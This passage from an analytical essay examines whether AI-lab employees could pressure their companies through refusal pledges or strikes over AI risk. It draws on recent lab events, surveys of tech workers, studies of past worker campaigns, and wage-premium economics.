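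Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said developers kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Neither Hubinger nor Marks resigned. Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, and Amodei had just published an essay arguing that pacing AI did not mean halting training.

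Some of these colleagues might stop work if enough others did. But Hubinger also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, and someone who thinks their own work makes a catastrophe less likely may keep working no matter how many colleagues stop. A survey that asked only how dangerous people think AI is would therefore overestimate support for a stoppage, which is a good reason to ask what they would do about it, as the proposer plans.

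#### November's doubts and Anthropic's delay

By November, many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely, according to more than two dozen sources who spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Some thought the companies should stop training new models entirely, and some feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. Mills did not report that any of them had refused to work on the models.

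Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from pretraining to safety and security work indefinitely, and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help build its successor (Wright, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*).

The six-week delay is very close to what the conditional pledge was meant to achieve, and Anthropic acted without waiting for competitors. But management ordered the delay and can reverse it. Six weeks is also less than the commenter's lowest estimate of the leaders' advantage, so Anthropic could probably delay that long without losing its lead over the companies he distrusted. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the decision. Staff concern may have contributed, although an Anthropic spokesperson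 had already mentioned delays to pretraining in reply to Mills's questions.

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of employees at any leading developer collectively stopping work, or making a binding pledge to stop, over the danger of advanced AI. The "National Walkout to Freeze AI" on 20 October was a protest for the general public, which Irreplaceable organised with other campaign groups (Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*). It would also be legally risky for companies to agree on a slowdown among themselves. A lawsuit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of breaking antitrust law by making such an agreement (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)).

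### Whether researchers are becoming easier to replace

A stoppage pressures a company only if the company cannot carry on without the people who stop. Willison wrote in August that Anthropic produced 80 per cent of its code with Claude Code, its own programming tool. In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern." Anthropic's 14-day waiting period makes little sense unless its models already contribute substantially to building the next ones.

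These facts do not show how much leverage researchers have lost. Suppose 1,000 researchers each direct a group of AI agents, and 200 of them walk out. If the other 800 can each direct a quarter more agents, the company loses no research output. If they are already checking as much work as they can, the company loses a fifth of its output, and each departure reduces output by more than it would have before, because each researcher was getting more done. So a researcher's leverage can rise while AI writes most of the code, then fall sharply once AI can choose and check experiments without much supervision.

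Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, found that top researchers were still extremely scarce in October. Competition in 2025 had pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor said chief executives had to take safety and regulation seriously to keep such people. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees said they had helped push the company towards supporting state regulation. OpenAI's spokesperson instead attributed the company's policy positions to the rapid progress of its technology.

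None of this required stopping work, and it concerned donations and lobbying, which cost a company much less than a delayed model. OpenAI also dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which showed that its tolerance had limits.

The proposal's trigger counts every employee equally, even those who could not train the next model, which is a weakness because elite researchers are scarce. Organisers could fix this by setting a separate threshold for the teams that train models, or by requiring signatures from a certain share of the people who could do that work. But those teams are small, so managers could more easily work out who had signed and offer them money.

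Waiting to strike could also reduce workers' leverage. In a discussion of *Do you work at an AI lab?*, one commenter warned that striking now "would just get you fired" but thought it might accomplish something in a year or two. Waiting would make sense if support were growing and researchers remained as hard to replace as ever. But if AI can run most of the research by then, a company might let the strikers go.

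The people most likely to walk out are also the most worried about safety. If AI systems continued the research without them, fewer careful people would be left to check what the systems were doing. The proposal partly avoids this by letting signers keep working on safety projects, but employers could remove that option by dismissing them.

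## What studies of many campaigns found

People mostly remember the campaigns that made headlines, which are a poor guide to how often employees win. Several researchers have therefore collected dozens or hundreds of cases. None of them has calculated a success rate, but their collections show which tactics workers choose and which demands are easy enough for companies to grant. Surveys and wage data help explain why so many refusals have little effect on employers.

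### The collections

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) discussed well-known examples from 2013 to 2019, including the campaign against autonomous weapons and the Maven petition. Belfield credited their successes to a strong shared culture and the scarcity of people with AI skills. But the paper also mentioned campaigns against immigration contracts at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce that had not clearly succeeded. Many of those workers also had scarce skills, so scarcity can't be the whole explanation.

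In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) drew on an archive of news reports about technology workers acting together. Of the 25 actions that involved AI, ten opposed specific corporate contracts. They ranged from the nine engineers who refused to build Google's air gap to a petition with thousands of signatures.

Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, sorted 150 ethics-related actions from the same archive by type. Of these, 73 were letters and petitions, 13 were protest assemblies and 11 were protest strikes. They put the Never Again pledge in the same category as the petitions, although its signers had promised to resign in some circumstances. Their count therefore can't show whether refusal pledges work better than petitions.

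Abdalla searched US newspapers for worker actions at Google and Microsoft, including those by people who acted alone. Of the 153 actions, 33 were anonymous leaks, 33 were passive internal protests such as petitions, and 25 were lawsuits. Abdalla argues that workers now win less often, but did not record which actions succeeded, so that claim rests on examples.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful study of outcomes. It examines 43 disputes over AI systems. Employees started only some of these, while others began with students, benefit claimants or people living near planned data centres.

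| Study | Sample | How it treats success |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Selected examples, 2013–2019 | Describes notable successes without a fixed test |
| Nedzhvetskaya and Tan | 25 AI-related actions out of more than 300, 2010–2020 | No outcome measure |
| Boag and colleagues | 150 ethics-related actions up to 2021 | Describes three chosen successes |
| Abdalla | 153 actions at two companies, late 1980s to March 2025 | Asks activists to rate the impact of each tactic |
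| Pi and colleagues | 43 disputes, chosen from 87 candidates | Sorts outcomes into four levels |

### Cheap and expensive demands

Pi and colleagues sort outcomes into relief for individuals, changes to an AI system, wider policy reforms, and little or no change. Four of the disputes they studied ended within a year. In one, British students forced the government to abandon an algorithm that had set their A-level grades in 2020. In another, Stanford University dropped an algorithm for allocating Covid vaccines after it had passed over most of the hospital's junior doctors. In all four, the harm was obvious, people knew which institution was responsible, and that institution had an easy alternative, such as teachers' assessments in the British case.

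Employees who oppose a military contract seldom have those advantages. The harm may lie in the future or in another country, and the company's only alternative may be to give up the business. The researchers contrast the quick successes with Project Nimbus, where Google had both a binding contract and a commercial interest in continuing. They conclude that a large coalition can't make up for the lack of a feasible alternative or of anyone able to enforce a change. This is plausible, but they derived their explanations from the same 43 cases they explain, and nobody has yet tested those explanations on new cases.

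A boycott in South Korea fits the pattern. In April 2018, 50 academics pledged not to collaborate with KAIST, a leading technical university, because they feared that its joint research centre with an arms company would develop autonomous weapons. Belfield reports that KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons. The academics could boycott KAIST without leaving their jobs, and the university could satisfy them with a public statement.

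In smaller disputes inside companies, too, concerns that challenged an organisation's main goals were harder to resolve than those about a fault or a single feature. This finding comes from *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023), which reports a summer 2022 survey of 115 software engineers about ethical concerns at work and interviews with 21 of them. One engineer noticed a safety problem in simulations of construction cranes, and the company investigated and found a data-entry error. Another, at a payday lender, objected to the whole business but saw no point in threatening to quit unless the founders closed it, expecting them to answer, "Alright, leave, I guess."

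Military uses were the most common concern, raised by 17 respondents, followed by privacy, advertising and surveillance. The researchers had invited people with ethical concerns to take part, so these figures do not measure how common such concerns are among engineers generally.

Abdalla asked current and recent employees of Google and Microsoft who had taken part in protests to compare 37 tactics. They ranked quitting second of eight groups of tactics for risk, but in the lower half for impact. They thought quitting in protest was much more effective than leaving quietly, and only slightly riskier. Strikes and disruptive protests scored high on both risk and impact. Only five people completed the full exercise, and their rankings are informed opinions rather than measurements.

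### What engineers feel able to do

The engineers who spoke to Widder and colleagues responded to ethical problems in many ways, from suggesting a technical fix to resigning. Money worries, insecure immigration status, workplace culture and their employers' incentives limited what they could achieve. The researchers concluded that teaching engineers to recognise ethical problems isn't enough, because many already do but lack the power to fix them.

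Sum and colleagues found a similar lack of power among 44 labour organisers at 28 American workplaces. Many described unstable jobs and workforces split between employees and contractors, which made organising harder. The study recruited participants mainly through activist networks, and three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns. They also withheld some findings that employers might use against unions. The study is therefore better evidence of the obstacles committed organisers face than of what ordinary engineers want.

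Most developers may be willing to do work that activists would refuse. In 2024 researchers from the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo surveyed 421 developers. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), 74 per cent said they would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties," such as a security tool for watching citizens. More than half had regretted the social impact of something they had worked on at their current company. The question about restricting freedoms was hypothetical and broad enough to include mild restrictions. Still, people usually want to look principled in surveys, so the true share may be higher.

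### What scruples cost an employer

If enough people dislike a job on moral grounds, an employer has to pay more to fill it. Economists call this extra pay a compensating differential. In *What Price the Moral High Ground?* (1996), the economist Robert Frank asked Cornell University students to choose between pairs of similar jobs. Almost nine in ten would rather write advertisements for the American Cancer Society than for Camel cigarettes. On average, they wanted about $24,000 a year more to switch to Camel. Scruples were easier to express because the students did not have to turn down a real salary.

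In *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020), Schneider, Brun and Weber looked for the same effect in actual pay by combining people's ratings of how immoral different kinds of work seemed with data on the Swiss labour market. Work that people considered more immoral paid better. This could be because such industries are more profitable or demand rarer skills, so the economists also ran a laboratory experiment in which they controlled whether the work was immoral. The immoral work again paid more.

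They also found that the participants who minded immoral acts least were the most likely to take the immoral work. Outside the laboratory, these people were also relatively keen on jobs that others considered immoral.

A wage premium depends on the last worker an employer needs to hire, not on how strongly the average worker objects. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 engineers have the skills to build a surveillance system. Thirty would do it for ordinary pay, 30 would want an extra $20,000 a year, 30 would want an extra $100,000, and ten would refuse at any price. Among the 90 who have a price, the average is $40,000. If the company pays everyone on the project the same premium, its costs are:

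| Engineers needed | Premium for each | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 50 | $20,000 | $1 million |
| 80 | $100,000 | $8 million |
| 95 | No amount is enough | The project cannot go ahead as planned |

If all the signers of a refusal pledge come from the 40 engineers with the strongest objections, the pledge doesn't raise the cost of a 25-person project, because the company can hire from the 30 who are willing. But if a campaign persuades ten of those 30 to hold out for an extra $20,000 a year, the company has to hire five of them at that price. Paying all 25 engineers the same premium costs $500,000 a year, while paying it privately to only those five costs $100,000.

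A campaign therefore puts more pressure on an employer by winning over people with mild doubts than by strengthening the views of committed opponents. It may have many people to persuade. When Aiken, Kagan and Page of Georgetown University surveyed 160 American AI professionals for a 2020 report, about a quarter viewed working with the Pentagon negatively, while most were positive or neutral.

Sorting can also lower the premium over time, as people who mind the work less replace the objectors who leave. The premium may speed this up by attracting people who care more about pay than about what they build.

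No published study appears to have measured the pay premium for military AI work. It could be close to zero for ordinary software engineering, which many people can do, and very large for work that only a few dozen researchers understand. An employer would pay even a very large premium if the contract were worth more.

### Leverage and the job market

When Belfield wrote, AI specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Estimates of the number of such specialists ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000. Even the head of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, had recently said, "The best thing AI researchers can do is vote with their feet." Some had apparently done so. In a small British survey from 2019, 16 per cent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of technology workers overall.

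Belfield warned that this bargaining power could shrink if the supply of trained workers grew faster than demand, or if companies moved from research to more routine work. The market stayed strong for most software engineers for a couple more years. In *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (May 2022), Widder told engineers with unresolved concerns that they could find another job with little or no loss of pay.

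That advice soon became outdated. The job site Indeed's index of US software job postings was more than twice its pre-pandemic level in early 2022 but about a third below it by mid-2025. Layoffs.fyi, which tracks announced job cuts worldwide, counted about 165,000 technology layoffs in 2022, 264,000 in 2023, 153,000 in 2024 and more than 120,000 in 2025. In February 2026 Andrew Duca, founder of a tax software company, told IT Brew that workers now asked themselves, "if I actually lose this job, can I even get another one?"

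A weak job market makes a threat to resign less believable. It also makes the threat easier for the employer to ignore, because more qualified people are looking for work. The weak market has largely not affected the few researchers who can lead the development of an advanced AI model, and companies still compete fiercely for them.

Unions have not made up for most workers' loss of leverage. Union membership fell from 10.5 per cent of employees in 2018 to 9.9 per cent in 2024, and from 6.4 to 5.9 per cent in the private sector, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. OnLabor's *Tech worker activism presents opportunities for building worker power* points out that technology workers have been less likely to belong to a union than American workers in general.

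The job market does not explain everything, however. In Abdalla's data, reported activism at Google and Microsoft peaked in the late 2010s and declined before the mass layoffs began. It did not return to its peak in 2021 and early 2022, even though engineers were extremely hard to hire. Google's dismissal of several activists in 2019 may have discouraged others, and remote work during the pandemic probably made organising harder. Newspapers may also have lost interest in activism and reported less of it.

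Ethical campaigns can still leave workers better organised. In *Unlikely Organizers*, Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) used an original dataset and found that workers at a company were more likely to campaign over pay and working conditions if they had campaigned on social issues six months to a year earlier. They attribute this to employees getting to know and trust one another during the first campaign, and to clashes with management that then push them towards labour organising.

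Some companies may employ more politically active people, who campaign on many issues, so the regression doesn't prove that one kind of activism causes the other. But the order of events supports a causal link, and Google DeepMind's union drive followed the same order. The study measured whether workers organised but didn't measure whether they won anything.

### Problems with counting wins

A campaign that looks like a success can look like a failure a few years later. In 2022 Boag and colleagues counted the Maven petition among their three successes and described the weapons clause in Google's AI Principles as part of the result. Google removed that clause in 2025. Other concessions last longer than first announced. In June 2020 Amazon suspended sales of facial recognition to the police for one year, and the following May it extended the ban indefinitely.

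A formal commitment won by a campaign may also take years to carry out. Pi and colleagues describe a lawsuit over the formula that Idaho used to set care budgets for people with disabilities. The state agreed in 2017 to replace the formula but had not fully done so by 2026. Recording each outcome after one year and again after five would give a much better idea of what campaigns achieve.

It can be hard even to tell whether workers got what they wanted. In 2020 Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel its contract with the Seattle police. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan note that Microsoft ignored this demand but soon stopped police departments from using its facial recognition software. Researchers would count this as a failure if they looked only at the demand, but might count it as a partial win if they considered the employees' wider aim. Similarly, Amazon's shareholders rejected a climate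 resolution that employees supported in 2019, with 70 per cent of votes cast against it, but the company announced a major climate pledge later that year.

News archives also miss quiet concessions. Rob Howard, a veteran developer, told IT Brew that many organisations will move people off a project they don't want to work on. Such moves rarely make the news, and the same is true when a manager decides not to bid for a contract because staff would object, which might be the most important influence employees have. The archives also miss quiet defeats, such as when an engineer complains and then does the work anyway. Nobody knows which omission is more common, so correcting for both could raise or lower the apparent success rate.

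The hardest problem is separating employees' influence from other causes. Boag and colleagues count the facial recognition bans as a success for technology workers, but their timeline includes many other causes. Academics warned about police use of the technology in 2016 and published evidence of racial and gender bias in 2018. Dozens of civil rights groups lobbied Amazon in May 2018, a month before 500 of its employees signed a letter. Amazon did not act until two years later, when millions of people were protesting against the police murder of George Floyd. Researchers could partly separate these causes by comparing contracts that employees opposed with similar contracts that they did not oppose, but none of the existing collections includes the unopposed contracts.
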